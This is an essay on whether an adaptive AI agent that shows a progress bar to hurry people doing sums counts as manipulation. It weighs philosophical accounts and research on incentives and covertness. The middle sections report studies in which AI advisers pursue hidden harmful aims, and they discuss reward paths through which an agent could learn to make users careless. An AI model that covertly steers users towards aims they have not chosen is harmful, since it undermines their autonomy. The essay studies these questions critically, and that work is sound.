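The natural reply is that some means come with the task. Anyone who sits an exam expects a clock, and the progress bar is far closer to a clock than to a dog. But a clock does not record her answers and use them to choose when to hurry her. Most people would not expect this from a program for practising sums, so her consent to the sums probably doesn't extend to it. The obvious solution is to ask her. (Whether her answer means much when the person asking is her employer or her teacher is a harder problem.)

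It is less clear what she should agree to if the program keeps changing. Clowes and colleagues quote a proposal that manufacturers should never update an AI tool that has become part of someone's mind without that person's informed consent. They think this may be too strict, because users expect a company to fix errors and might not want to hear about each fix. For a progress bar, it seems reasonable to ask her once to agree to the range of things the program may do, and to ask again if its makers change what it is designed to improve. She might accept a program designed to increase correct answers and refuse one designed only to increase speed.

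### When the argument works

The parity argument seems sound when the following are true:

- She has chosen the task, and the score measures what she wants from it. For most people doing sums, this means correct answers as well as speed.
- She knows that a program decides when to hurry her and what it is trying to improve, and she has agreed to this as well as to the task. Clowes and colleagues warn that tools which are easy to use often obscure their makers' goals.
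- She can turn the bar off and lose nothing except its help.
- The program, or someone supervising it, checks for the harms that a decent coach would look out for, including mistakes and distress, and eases off when they appear.
- There is evidence that the bar helps people like her, and preferably that it helps her.

Xu and Zhang's trial met only some of these conditions, because the participants could not turn the bar off and the agent did not check for mistakes or anxiety. Someone who installed a similar program at home, with an off switch and a count of her errors, could meet all of them. If the program helped her, it would be hard to say what was wrong with using it, or what it did to her that a good coach would not do.

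## The view that this is manipulation

Most people would call it manipulation if a shop assistant hurried a customer by falsely saying that someone else wanted the last coat. People who object to the progress bar think it does much the same, because it makes the woman at the screen hurry when nothing depends on her speed. They object to the kind of program that Xu and Zhang tested, but they need not object to one that she installs at home, with an off switch and a count of her errors.

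The bar differs from the shop assistant's story in that Xu and Zhang's participants knew the five seconds meant nothing. Whether that keeps the bar from being manipulative depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, and most leave open whether manipulation is always wrong, so the bar could fit one and still be harmless.

### Influence that bypasses reason

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this describes subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes someone buy a drink without weighing anything up. The bar is different because the woman at the screen sees it, knows what it is and could decide to ignore it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, by such a high standard, Irving's nagging and guilt trips wouldn't be manipulation either, since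 Tonya notices them and thinks about them. Passing this test is therefore only weak evidence that the bar isn't manipulative.

A looser reading counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation. This includes the bar, since it gives her no reason to hurry. But it also includes frightening pictures of what smoking does to the lungs and dressing up for a job interview, and few people would call either manipulative.

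The encyclopedia also quotes some more careful versions, including Jason Hanna's suggestion that manipulation uses non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On his version, whether the bar manipulates someone varies from person to person. It doesn't manipulate a daydreamer if it improves her thinking by making her concentrate, but it may manipulate someone whose thinking gets worse because she falls back on a shortcut, as Beilock and DeCaro's students did under pressure. A program that doesn't count errors can't detect which effect the bar has had.

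Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and this fits the bar better. In the trial, pay depended on accuracy and speed only broke ties, so participants had the same small reason to hurry on every sum, while the bar came and went. A defender could reply that the agent roughly tracks a different reason. Someone whose mind has wandered has reason to refocus, and the agent can respond when she slows down. This would be a good reply if slow answers usually meant a wandering mind. But people also slow down because a sum is hard or they are anxious, and the agent receives the same numbers in each case.

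### Trickery and unfounded urgency

The philosopher Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. On his account, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant. Someone then acts manipulatively if he tries to make another person's mental states break such norms. The standard example is Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into a jealous rage by making him believe that his wife is unfaithful.

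On Noggle's norms, the bar in Xu and Zhang's study seems to induce at least one faulty state and perhaps two. Urgency suits a situation in which being late has consequences, and here it had none. Some participants also found that the bar distracted them from the sums. It did not, however, give participants a false belief about the deadline.

If she knows that the deadline is meaningless, nobody has tricked her into a false belief, but she can still feel the urgency, just as a nervous flyer can know that planes are safe and still be afraid. Noggle's norm is that emotions should suit the situation, so her knowledge doesn't make the urgency appropriate. It does give her a chance to discount the feeling when she decides how long to spend on a sum. Most of the participants interviewed seem not to have discounted it fully, because they raced the bar anyway.

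Whether an influence is manipulative also depends on whose standards apply. Noggle uses the influencer's own. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* observes that this avoids difficult debates about autonomy and practical rationality. Xu and Zhang presumably think a little urgency is a good state for doing sums. If so, they were trying to bring participants closer to what they considered ideal, and by Noggle's definition they weren't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty state must typically, or probably, be against the person's interests, so a bar that helps her would not count as manipulation.

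The underlying disagreement is about what makes urgency faulty. If it is faulty whenever nothing is urgent, the bar induces a fault by design. If it is faulty only when it makes her worse at what she is doing, the bar might improve her state. The first view seems closer to how people normally judge emotions, since Othello's jealousy would still be inappropriate if it made him a better general.

### Pressure that falls short of force

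Philosophers who think manipulation is a kind of pressure mostly mean giving someone something to lose by refusing, so time pressure alone wouldn't necessarily make the bar manipulative on their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, and nobody forces him, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor.

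In Xu and Zhang's trial, a wrong answer cost a dollar, but there was no penalty for ignoring the bar. At most, the bar made it slightly unpleasant to take longer than five seconds, much as nagging makes it unpleasant to keep saying no. If a supervisor could see how often each worker beat the bar, slow answers would have consequences, and the pressure would be more like the doctor's.

Joel Rudinow argues that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Racing a meaningless bar may well be a weakness, but it is hard to believe that people couldn't resist doing so. One woman in the agent's group said she soon got used to the bar.

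Noggle has since tried to unite trickery and pressure, arguing in 2025 that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery gives her a faulty mental state, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement. If she thinks she ought to check a subtraction but presses the key anyway because she sees the bar filling, she makes the second kind of mistake. If the bar makes her skip a pointless third check or stop thinking about lunch, she has made no mistake. Simply racing the bar is not a mistake either, any more than racing a friend to the corner is.

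Applying this account requires knowing what she thought she ought to do at that moment. The trial's ratings of attention and anxiety don't measure this. Errors would be a rough substitute, but the study was too small to detect a slight increase in them.

### A visible bar and a hidden policy

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". They imagine someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, her friends parade the finest martinis in front of her until she gives in. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because she knows what her friends are doing and can take it into account. In another version, different friends want her to stay sober, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides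 not to drink, unaware that anyone planned this. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though she agrees that not drinking is the better choice.

The progress bar is as visible as the martinis, but the policy for when to show it is less visible, more like the second group's plan.

Susser and colleagues call an influence hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Not knowing exactly how it works is not enough. Smokers may know nothing about the psychology behind the pictures on cigarette packets, but they can guess that the health authorities want to put them off smoking. Susser and colleagues would call the influence hidden if the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers.

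Most people would probably assume that a progress bar relates to the task, such as by showing a time limit. Few would guess that a program uses their last ten response times to decide when to show it. Someone who discovered this about the software she uses at work could reasonably feel that her employer had manipulated her. A participant in an experiment has less reason to complain, because she expects researchers to vary what she sees without explaining every detail. On this account, the same program could be manipulative in an office but not in Xu and Zhang's laboratory.

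Susser and colleagues think that manipulators typically exploit weaknesses, and the bar seems to exploit one. They describe how Uber would tell drivers who were trying to stop work that they were only $10 away from making $330, an arbitrary figure that exploited people's preoccupation with reaching goals. The five-second goal is just as arbitrary, and people tried to reach it too.

They also worry more about an influence when it targets an individual more closely. The regulating agent is a mild case, since it responds to each person's times but has the same policy for everyone. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives a shorter definition of online manipulation that includes targeting, and the bar fits that definition less well.

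If hidden influence works because people are unaware of it, exposing it should help them resist. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people who asked an AI system for advice while it pursued a hidden and harmful aim. Some participants saw on-screen warnings about the system's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the system's aim than other participants' beliefs did. This is fairly strong evidence that exposure protects people's beliefs, but the warnings also made participants think the system was less ethical and reliable, so general distrust may explain part of the effect.

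Disclosure may do less to weaken the bar's effect. Xu and Zhang's participants hurried even though they knew the bar carried no penalty. Telling them about the policy as well might have reduced the effect, but nobody has tested this.

Their racing is also hard to explain on the hidden-influence account. When critics mention open influences such as guilt trips, Susser and colleagues reply that a person who can't resist has been coerced, and that one who can resist but doesn't has acted on bad reasons. Neither description fits people who race a bar they know is meaningless. They weren't coerced, because they could have taken eight seconds over a sum without penalty. They also didn't mistake the bar for a reason to hurry, but they felt hurried and went faster. So an open influence on someone's state can apparently work without coercion or persuasion.

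Under nearly all of these accounts, the bar would count as manipulation in the following hypothetical case. A firm puts the program above its clerks' data-entry forms without explaining it. The clerks take the five seconds for a real limit and expect trouble if they exceed it, so they submit entries that they think they ought to check. The firm knows this and likes the results. The clerks have a false belief, act against their better judgement out of fear, and don't know that a program controls when the bar appears. Xu and Zhang's trial had few of these features, which is why the accounts disagree about it.

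### Whether these definitions apply to arousal

A defender of the bar can object that definitions of manipulation designed for beliefs and choices are unsuited to judging it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. The woman at the screen was already inclined to do the sums, and the bar mainly changes her state while she does them.

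The definitions give odd results when applied to arousal, because alertness can't be false the way a belief can. A person's heart rate may be too high for careful work, but it doesn't misrepresent anything, so a trickery account gives no grounds for objecting to it.

Accounts based on reasons have the opposite problem of covering too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk thinks manipulation means influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to do what the influencer wants. The progress bar fits this definition well, because the agent's reward depends on her speed and not on whether she has any reason to hurry. But giving a tired driver coffee also seems to fit, because coffee reveals no reasons and the person offering it doesn't care whether it does.

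The objection therefore has some force, but it applies better to coffee than to the bar. Coffee makes her alert without making her think of anything in particular, whereas the bar makes her feel that time is running out, which can be true or false. Part of the bar's effect may be plain alertness and part may be unfounded urgency, and trickery accounts apply only to the urgency. An experiment could separate the two by comparing the bar with a tone or a brief vibration that increases alertness without suggesting a deadline. If the tone worked as well, designers could drop the pretend deadline, which would remove much of the reason for the complaint.

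States also influence choices. In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina argues that AI systems able to steer people's emotions could interfere with their deliberation, because emotions help people decide what to do. On the stronger of two views she discusses, an emotion is the moral judgement, and reasoning justifies it afterwards. On the weaker view, emotions make a person's values more salient while she deliberates. Farina's examples come from moral reasoning, but she thinks the point may apply to reasoning in general. Even on the weaker view, urgency could make speed seem important to someone who had meant to put accuracy first, so that she stops checking sooner.

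How much this matters depends on the task. In mental arithmetic, people decide little more than when to stop checking. In van der Vegt and colleagues' study, people who felt rushed while answering medical questions more often replaced correct answers with wrong ones, though harder questions may explain some of this. A progress bar above a question about treatment could influence which treatment someone chooses, so it would be misleading to say the bar changed only the person's state.

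Farina doesn't think that every influence on emotion is manipulation. She describes a woman who wants to run more often but dislikes running alone. A friend who texts to invite her on a morning run influences her openly and helps her with her own goal. Farina also accepts that an app could do good by helping people regulate an emotion that leads them to dangerous behaviour. She thinks manipulation requires an injustice, and in her examples the injustice is that the person can't find out why someone is influencing her. By that standard, the bar might be objectionable because its policy is hidden, but not because it affects arousal.

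### Rosenberg's feedback loop

Louis Rosenberg, an engineer who built an early augmented-reality system in 1992, thinks the main danger is the feedback loop. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2025) is mostly about glasses that add computer-generated objects and people to what the wearer sees. In one scenario, a man in a coffeehouse overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The couple are computer-generated, and a sponsor has paid for their conversation. They talk more about the car's performance when he pays more attention to their remarks about the engine, and they stop discussing the sound system when his attention fades.

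Rosenberg compares this to a thermostat, with the man in the place of the house. The sponsor's aim, which Rosenberg calls the Influence Objective, takes the place of the chosen temperature. An AI system of this kind works in four steps:

1. It directs an influence at an individual.
2. It detects how he reacts.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats these steps to achieve the objective as well as it can.

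According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen holds that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. He considers this metaphor essential to the concept, and here it is almost literal.

The regulating agent goes through the same four steps to lower the average response time. But it has only two tactics, so it can't discover a new weakness in her, as a system that talks to people might. The trial also doesn't show whether reacting to people added anything. Rosenberg supports his own claim that loops are dangerous mainly with scenarios, and he doesn't measure how much a loop adds to an influence.

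The loop alone can't be enough for manipulation. When a runner asks a treadmill to keep her heart rate at 140 beats a minute, the machine sets a speed, measures her heart rate, adjusts the speed, and repeats. It goes through all four steps, but nobody thinks it manipulates her.

Rosenberg could reply that the treadmill has no Influence Objective in his sense. He writes about targeted influence, the objectives he describes typically come from a paying sponsor, and he welcomes augmentation that serves the user's own interests. This reply may work, depending on what counts as an Influence Objective. If any goal for the user's behaviour or bodily state counts, then so does the treadmill's goal of 140 beats a minute, as do the goals of most adaptive aids.

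Perhaps a loop counts as manipulation only if its objective is to persuade. Rosenberg wants to ban real-time loops in which AI agents "work to optimize their persuasive impact". This ban would not cover the treadmill, but it probably wouldn't cover the progress bar either, since nobody is using the bar to convince her of anything.

A more promising condition is that the objective comes from someone other than the user and doesn't serve her interests. The treadmill then isn't manipulative, because the runner chose her own target, and it still wouldn't be if a physiotherapist had chosen the target for her recovery. The coffeehouse is manipulative, because a sponsor wants to sell the man a car whether or not he needs one. The progress bar could be either, depending on whether the user wants the speed that the program rewards. This condition keeps the account from counting every adaptive aid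 as manipulation, but the account then separates manipulation from help mostly by the objective and very little by the loop.

Another treadmill is more like the progress bar. Suppose the runner sets her own pace, and whenever her heart rate drops, the machine plays the sound of footsteps catching up with her. She knows nobody is there but speeds up anyway. She might enjoy this if she had chosen the setting, but she would have good reason to complain if the gym had switched on the same loop without telling her, in order to advertise how many calories its members burn.

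The loop still matters, because it helps whoever controls the footsteps find the moments when she is most likely to respond. It seems best to treat the loop as something that can make manipulation more effective, rather than as what makes an influence manipulative.

### Whether a manipulative influence has to be wrong

An influence could be manipulative without being wrong. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate questions in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which presents PUPPET, a taxonomy for conversations between people and AI systems. They judge how manipulative an influence is by how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness and how closely it targets the individual, though it need not have all three features. They judge whether it is wrong by whether it benefits the user or serves a competing interest, how vulnerable the user is, whether she can reverse what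 she does as a result, and how much more power the influencer has.

By these criteria the bar is somewhat manipulative. People can see it but not the policy behind it, it plays on a common weakness, and it adapts to the person within a session. Still, Xu and Zhang's use of it looks fairly harmless. The participants wanted to do well, the session was short, and a hasty answer could cost them only a little money. If an employer used the same bar to set pay, it would be just as manipulative by the first set of criteria but much harder to defend by the second.

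Shen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,035 people asked an AI system for everyday advice. In some conversations the system had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making her dependent on it, and in others it had one that was meant to be good for her. Existing automated methods for detecting manipulation didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed. A tactic can therefore fit someone's definition of manipulation without having much effect. The experiment measured beliefs, not arousal or speed, but it is a reason not to assume that the bar has a powerful effect on people just because it is labeled manipulation.

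One of the encyclopedia's cases is closer to the progress bar. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. According to the encyclopedia, it is plausible that this isn't wrong on balance, but that it would have been better to help her without manipulation. Something similar may be true of a person who has decided to finish her sums but keeps drifting off. Even if the bar is an acceptable way to help her, it would be better to tell her that she has slowed down and ask whether she wants a break, if that worked equally well.

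Jongepier and Klenk warn in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that people sometimes assume a technology must be wrong because it is manipulative, although some manipulation may be unproblematic or even desirable. In the same book, Barnhill proposes that philosophers spend less time asking whether an influence really is manipulation and more time working out what concerns people are expressing when they call it manipulative, and whether those concerns are justified.

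People who call the progress bar manipulative seem to have at least two objections: it makes her feel urgency when nothing is urgent, and she doesn't know how or why the program chooses when to act. Explaining the program to her would end the secrecy, but it might do little to reduce the urgency.

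## The view that autonomy matters more than the label

If the progress bar manipulates the woman at the screen, it is hard to identify the manipulator. Noggle's account requires someone who tries to give her a faulty mental state, and Susser and colleagues require someone who hides the influence on purpose. The regulating agent controls when she sees the bar, but it is a program that maximizes a reward and may have no intentions.

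Xu and Zhang chose the bar because they wanted people to feel time passing, but nobody intended a particular person to see it on her fortieth sum. When the agent reduced the pressure after the first 20 sums, Xu and Zhang could only guess why. Someone who objects to the bar's timing can't point to anybody who intended it, though she can blame the designers for the bar itself.

Even the intentions of a company's designers may be hard to establish. Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that companies control their public statements carefully, so these are poor evidence of what a company intends. Each employee may truthfully deny having foreseen a harm that the company as a whole could have foreseen. It is also highly controversial whether an algorithm can intend anything.

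Some philosophers respond by looking for a definition of manipulation that a program could meet. Graff prefers to ask how the influence affects a person's autonomy, whatever we call it.

### Whether a program can manipulate anyone

Jessica Pepp and colleagues compare several views of what manipulation requires in their chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection. The strictest is that a manipulator needs a particular state of mind. Marcia Baron thinks manipulators must intend to get someone to do something while caring too little about that person as an agent. Kate Manne thinks this intention can be unconscious. In her example, Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her, without realizing that she wants them to feel guilty. But even an unconscious intention needs a mind, so on this view programs can't manipulate anyone if they don't have minds. Calling machines manipulative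 would then be speaking loosely, though it might still help people criticize and regulate them.

Pepp and colleagues prefer a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intentions, but they don't want it to cover every bad influence. In their example, Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, feels anxious and steps around it. The mud has caused a false belief and an unfounded fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. They therefore add that a thing's behaviour is manipulative only if the behaviour occurs partly because it tends to influence people in that way. The mud doesn't meet this condition, since its effect on people doesn't explain why it is there.

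The agent's bars meet this condition, because the agent learned to show them based on their tendency to make a simulated person faster. The random bars in the trial meet it only in part. Their timing had nothing to do with their effect, but Xu and Zhang used bars because bars make people feel pressed for time. Meeting the condition isn't enough to make an influence manipulative, though, since a treadmill that keeps a runner's heart rate at 140 also meets it. The condition has to be combined with an account of what makes an influence bad, such as Barnhill's, and that leads back to the dispute about whether the urgency is bad for her.

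Michael Klenk, who defines manipulation by indifference to whether an influence reveals reasons, also thinks that manipulation doesn't require a mind. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), he discusses software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps the most effective one. That version may trick people even though nobody meant it to. Klenk thinks that whoever uses the software can still be acting manipulatively, out of indifference to how the design works. Training the regulating agent was similar, since it kept whatever made the simulated person faster. Klenk used to call this indifference carelessness, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

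Klenk's test for indifference compares what the system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A program with that aim might tell her that she has slowed down, or remind her that a wrong answer costs a dollar. The agent showed her a bar, but its only other option was to show no bar, and neither gives her a reason to hurry. The verdict therefore follows from the options Xu and Zhang gave the agent, and would be the same for a program that showed the bar only when this made her more accurate. Klenk admits that his criterion might count all generative AI systems as manipulative, which would not help to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

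### Incentives in place of intentions

Computer scientists have tried to avoid the question of machine minds by looking at how a system learns. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases its reward during training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a causal diagram and tracing the paths from the system's actions to its reward. If a path runs through some feature of a person, the system has an incentive to change that feature.

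For an agent whose reward depends only on short response times, at least two paths run through the user:

- The bar makes her more alert, she answers sooner, and the reward rises.
- The bar makes her check less, she answers sooner, and the reward rises.

An agent that learned from real people would have both incentives, and nothing in its reward would favour the harmless one. But Xu and Zhang's agent learned from a simulated person whom the bar could not cause to make mistakes, so it could not gain reward by making the person check carelessly. Xu and Zhang seem to have done by accident something similar to a safety measure that Carroll and colleagues describe, in which designers deliberately hide an incentive by training a system on an inaccurate causal model.

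It gives users some protection, because the agent never learned to make people careless. But the agent also didn't learn to avoid making them careless, and the protection would disappear if it kept training on real users.

Carroll and colleagues also warn that systems have more opportunities to manipulate people when they optimize over long periods. If a later version of the agent were rewarded for how much a user improved over a month compared with her first week, it would have an incentive to slow her down in that first week.

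An incentive alone isn't manipulation. A system may never act on it, and many useful systems have one. For example, a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn can't be useful without an incentive to change what they believe.

Intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. There is no agreed way to measure this, but one idea they discuss is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If bars had slowed the simulated person down, training would presumably have produced an agent that rarely showed them. In this thin sense, the agent intends to make people faster but not to make them anxious, since neither its inputs nor its reward include anxiety.

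The bar is partly covert, since people can see it but not the policy behind it. Its harm is easier to assess than that of most systems. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues consider, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This definition is hard to apply to a social media feed, because it is unclear whether people without that feed would use another one or none. Xu and Zhang ran sessions without the bar, which provide a natural comparison, at least for the few things they measured.

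This approach is probably the most useful of the three for an engineer, because it identifies something to fix. If mistakes counted against the reward, the agent would have less incentive to make people careless, whether or not it has a mind. But Carroll and colleagues don't claim to have a definition of manipulation, so someone could assess the bar on all four dimensions and still not know whether to call it manipulative.

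### Judging the risk to autonomy

Graff thinks we can judge online influence without deciding whether to call it manipulation, and takes no position on that question. Graff argues that the influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. Similarly, if a neglected building collapses on its tenants, the housing company has wronged them, whatever it intended.

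On Graff's account, an autonomous person can act for good reasons, and her decisions also fit her commitments and plans. The main example is Alice, who has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her social media feed shows her photos of friends at parties, and when she feels insecure, it shows her an advertisement for concert tickets. Going to a concert may be perfectly reasonable. But if this happens night after night, she never learns French, and her evenings no longer reflect what she decided.

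An influence can damage either part of autonomy by weakening a person's abilities or by putting her in circumstances where she can't use them well. Graff writes about social media, but all four kinds of damage have a possible counterpart in the progress bar:

| What suffers | Graff's concern | What the bar might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting for good reasons, in the circumstances | Something that isn't a reason looks like one | She takes the five seconds for a real limit |
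| The ability to act for good reasons | She gets worse at judging what is true or deliberating | She gets used to answering before she has thought a sum through |
| Keeping to her plans, in the circumstances | A passing state tempts her away from them | She meant to put accuracy first but feels rushed and stops checking |
| The ability to make and keep to plans | She loses the self-esteem that this requires | After months of losing to the bar, she decides she is bad at maths and gives up |

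The first problem hardly arose in Xu and Zhang's trial, because participants knew the limit wasn't real. The temptation to stop checking is more plausible, because they raced against the bar anyway. The damage to abilities is speculative and would take much longer than one session to develop.

Duration matters a great deal on this view. Graff treats autonomy as a matter of degree and as a feature of someone's life, so one evening at a concert makes almost no difference to Alice's autonomy. Ten minutes of sums with a progress bar is trivial by the same standard, but a progress bar above every form a clerk fills in for five years might not be.

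Graff thinks social media algorithms are especially risky because they combine ignorance with precision. Their training ignores whether an influence gives people good reasons, yet they receive enough data to detect passing moods. The regulating agent's training ignores this too, but the agent is much less precise because it receives only response times. If the reward still depended only on speed and the agent learned from real users, the obvious improvement of adding a pupil or heart-rate sensor could help it find the moments when a user is easiest to rush. Designers should therefore correct the reward before they add the sensor.

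### Whether she can still pace herself

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) consider autonomy in one area of skill at a time, so a person can lose it in one area and keep it in others. They think autonomy in an area requires the competence to make informed judgements there and values that are really one's own.

On this view, not every loss of skill matters. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this is rarely a problem for someone who already has a feel for numbers. The progress bar looks harmless by that standard, because she still does every sum herself. But the program takes over part of another skill, which is noticing that she has slowed down and deciding whether to speed up.

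Pacing oneself is an example of metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Buijsman and colleagues count metacognition as part of competence, because people need it to tell whether they are making progress towards their goals. Losing the ability to pace oneself would be worse than getting slower at subtraction, since people need it in nearly everything they do.

The bar could weaken this skill by giving her less practice at catching her own lapses. It could also teach her to go by the bar instead of her own doubt. Without the bar, she might slow down and check a hard sum because she feels unsure of the answer. The bar fills at the same rate for every sum, so if she follows it, she may skip that check.

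Nobody seems to have tested this with progress bars, and the evidence from other tasks is only suggestive. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students used AI prompts to review each other's work. When the prompts stopped, their comments became shorter and more generic. This shows that the prompts had helped, but not that the students ended up worse at reviewing than if they had never had them. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI system kept making more errors after the help ended. Someone might similarly keep rushing after the bar is gone, though copying a mistaken classification is quite different from hurrying.

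The bar might instead teach people to pace themselves, and Xu and Zhang's trial was too short to show either effect. Researchers could test this by having one group practise for several weeks with the agent's bar, another with a bar they switch on themselves and a third with no bar, and then taking all the bars away. Besides average speed, they would then need to measure whether people still slow down for hard sums and recover quickly when their minds wander, as someone who can pace herself should.

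Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI help for skills that people need to keep, much as pilots have to keep up theirs. The program could easily provide this by leaving out the bar in every fifth session. Her results in those sessions would also show whether she was coming to depend on it.

### Whether autonomy is too broad a standard

Almost anything that influences people, including supermarket music, could affect their autonomy a little, and Graff's condition that the influencer could refrain rules out few cases. Graff admits having no clear-cut criteria and offers the account as a way of identifying cases that need investigation, so it doesn't give a yes-or-no answer about the progress bar.

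The objection is fair, but the view still helps us compare designs. A bar that disappears after two mistakes in a row leaves her better able to pursue her aim of being accurate than one that keeps appearing. That is true wherever we draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable influence.

Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen raise the different objection that accidental influences often stop people from acting autonomously anyway. Graff replies that what matters is whether an influence makes things substantially worse. This standard can count in the bar's favour, since a woman who has drifted into a daydream isn't governing her thought very well either.

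I think the lack of evidence is a more serious weakness than the breadth.

Graff compares risky algorithms to asbestos because exposing people to asbestos is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular person's cancer. But the comparison depends on asbestos being known to cause cancer. Graff's account requires the risk to be predictable, which is doubtful for progress bars because nobody has established that they damage anyone's autonomy. For now, the view gives researchers a good reason to test for lasting effects but only a weak reason to condemn the bar.

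### Whether dropping the word lets designers off

"Manipulation" is an accusation, and designers might find it milder to be told that they had put someone's autonomy at risk. The word also matters in law, because the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, suggest identifying such techniques by incentives, intent and covertness. Pepp and colleagues think a concept of manipulation that doesn't require intent would help regulators, who could then act against a system without judging anyone's state of mind.

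However, Graff's standard is in one way harder on designers. Designers accused of manipulation can reply that nobody meant to rush the users, but that is no defence against a charge of negligence if they should have known what would happen. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) allows for the same idea in law by listing foreseeable effects, alongside the designers' intentions, as a basis for holding an AI system to the standard we apply to people. A company that used Xu and Zhang's agent in its offices without checking for mistakes or anxiety couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that the program had learned its own policy.

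"Negligence" is too mild a word in some cases, such as when a firm knows its clerks mistake the bar for a real limit and it likes the results. "Manipulation" is the better word there, and using it is consistent with Graff's view.

### Where the two views disagree

Suppose a student uses a study app for one evening to finish a set of problems. She doesn't know that a program decides when to show her the progress bar, and nothing depends on beating it. The bar keeps her going, and she finishes with no more mistakes than usual. Someone who thinks manipulation is hidden influence, or that urgency should suit the situation, has grounds to object. Someone who holds the autonomy view has very little to object to, because the app helped her do what she had decided to do and one evening is too short for her to lose a skill.

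Suppose a school gives every seven-year-old a pacing program and explains to the children and their parents how it works. Its bar shows a sensible amount of time for each problem, the program counts mistakes, and the children's marks improve. On most accounts of manipulation, the school has not manipulated the children, because it hasn't tricked them or hidden anything from them. But if they reach thirteen unable to judge how long to spend on a problem, the school has left them without a skill they need. On the autonomy view, it should have checked much earlier how they managed without the bar.

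## Does it matter whether the signal is true and its purpose known?

The school in the last example showed children a realistic amount of time and explained what the bar was for. Xu and Zhang's bar showed an unrealistic amount of time, and its purpose was not explained. A designer could fix either fault without fixing the other.

Other researchers have built devices that change people's arousal or pace with sounds, pulses or clocks. Some of these signals are true and some are invented, and only some users know what the signals are for. Comparing the devices gives a rough idea of how much it matters whether a signal is true and whether users know its purpose.

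### Signals that report a person's real state

Medical Xpress' *Study demonstrates that a brain-computer interface can improve your performance* (2019) describes an experiment by Josef Faller, Paul Sajda and their colleagues at Columbia Engineering. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets steered a plane through a course of rectangular boxes. The boxes got narrower every 30 seconds, the pilots got more agitated, and most crashed partway through. A cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity, and a program used it to estimate their arousal. The pilots heard a slow synthetic heartbeat that got louder as their estimated arousal rose.

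The researchers randomly assigned each flight to true feedback, sham feedback or silence. With true feedback, people flew about 20 per cent longer and farther before they failed. Their pupils and heart-rate variability also indicated lower arousal. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the gaps between heartbeats, and it usually falls under stress. The sham sound doesn't track the pilot's arousal, so if people do better with the true sound, they must be benefiting from the information and not just from hearing a heartbeat. The researchers credit the true signal, but Medical Xpress doesn't give separate figures for sham and silence, so it is hard to tell how large that benefit was.

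This is better evidence for regulating arousal than the atomoxetine experiment, because the signal tracked each pilot's state from moment to moment, while every man in the atomoxetine experiment got the same dose whatever his state. But the task was designed to make people too agitated, so the experiment shows only that calming them helped, not that a similar signal could rouse someone who is drowsy.

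Even this signal was only partly true. Its loudness reflected the pilot's arousal, but its slow beat was not the pilot's own heartbeat. That may have been wise, since a frightened pilot's heart races, and hearing it might add to the fear.

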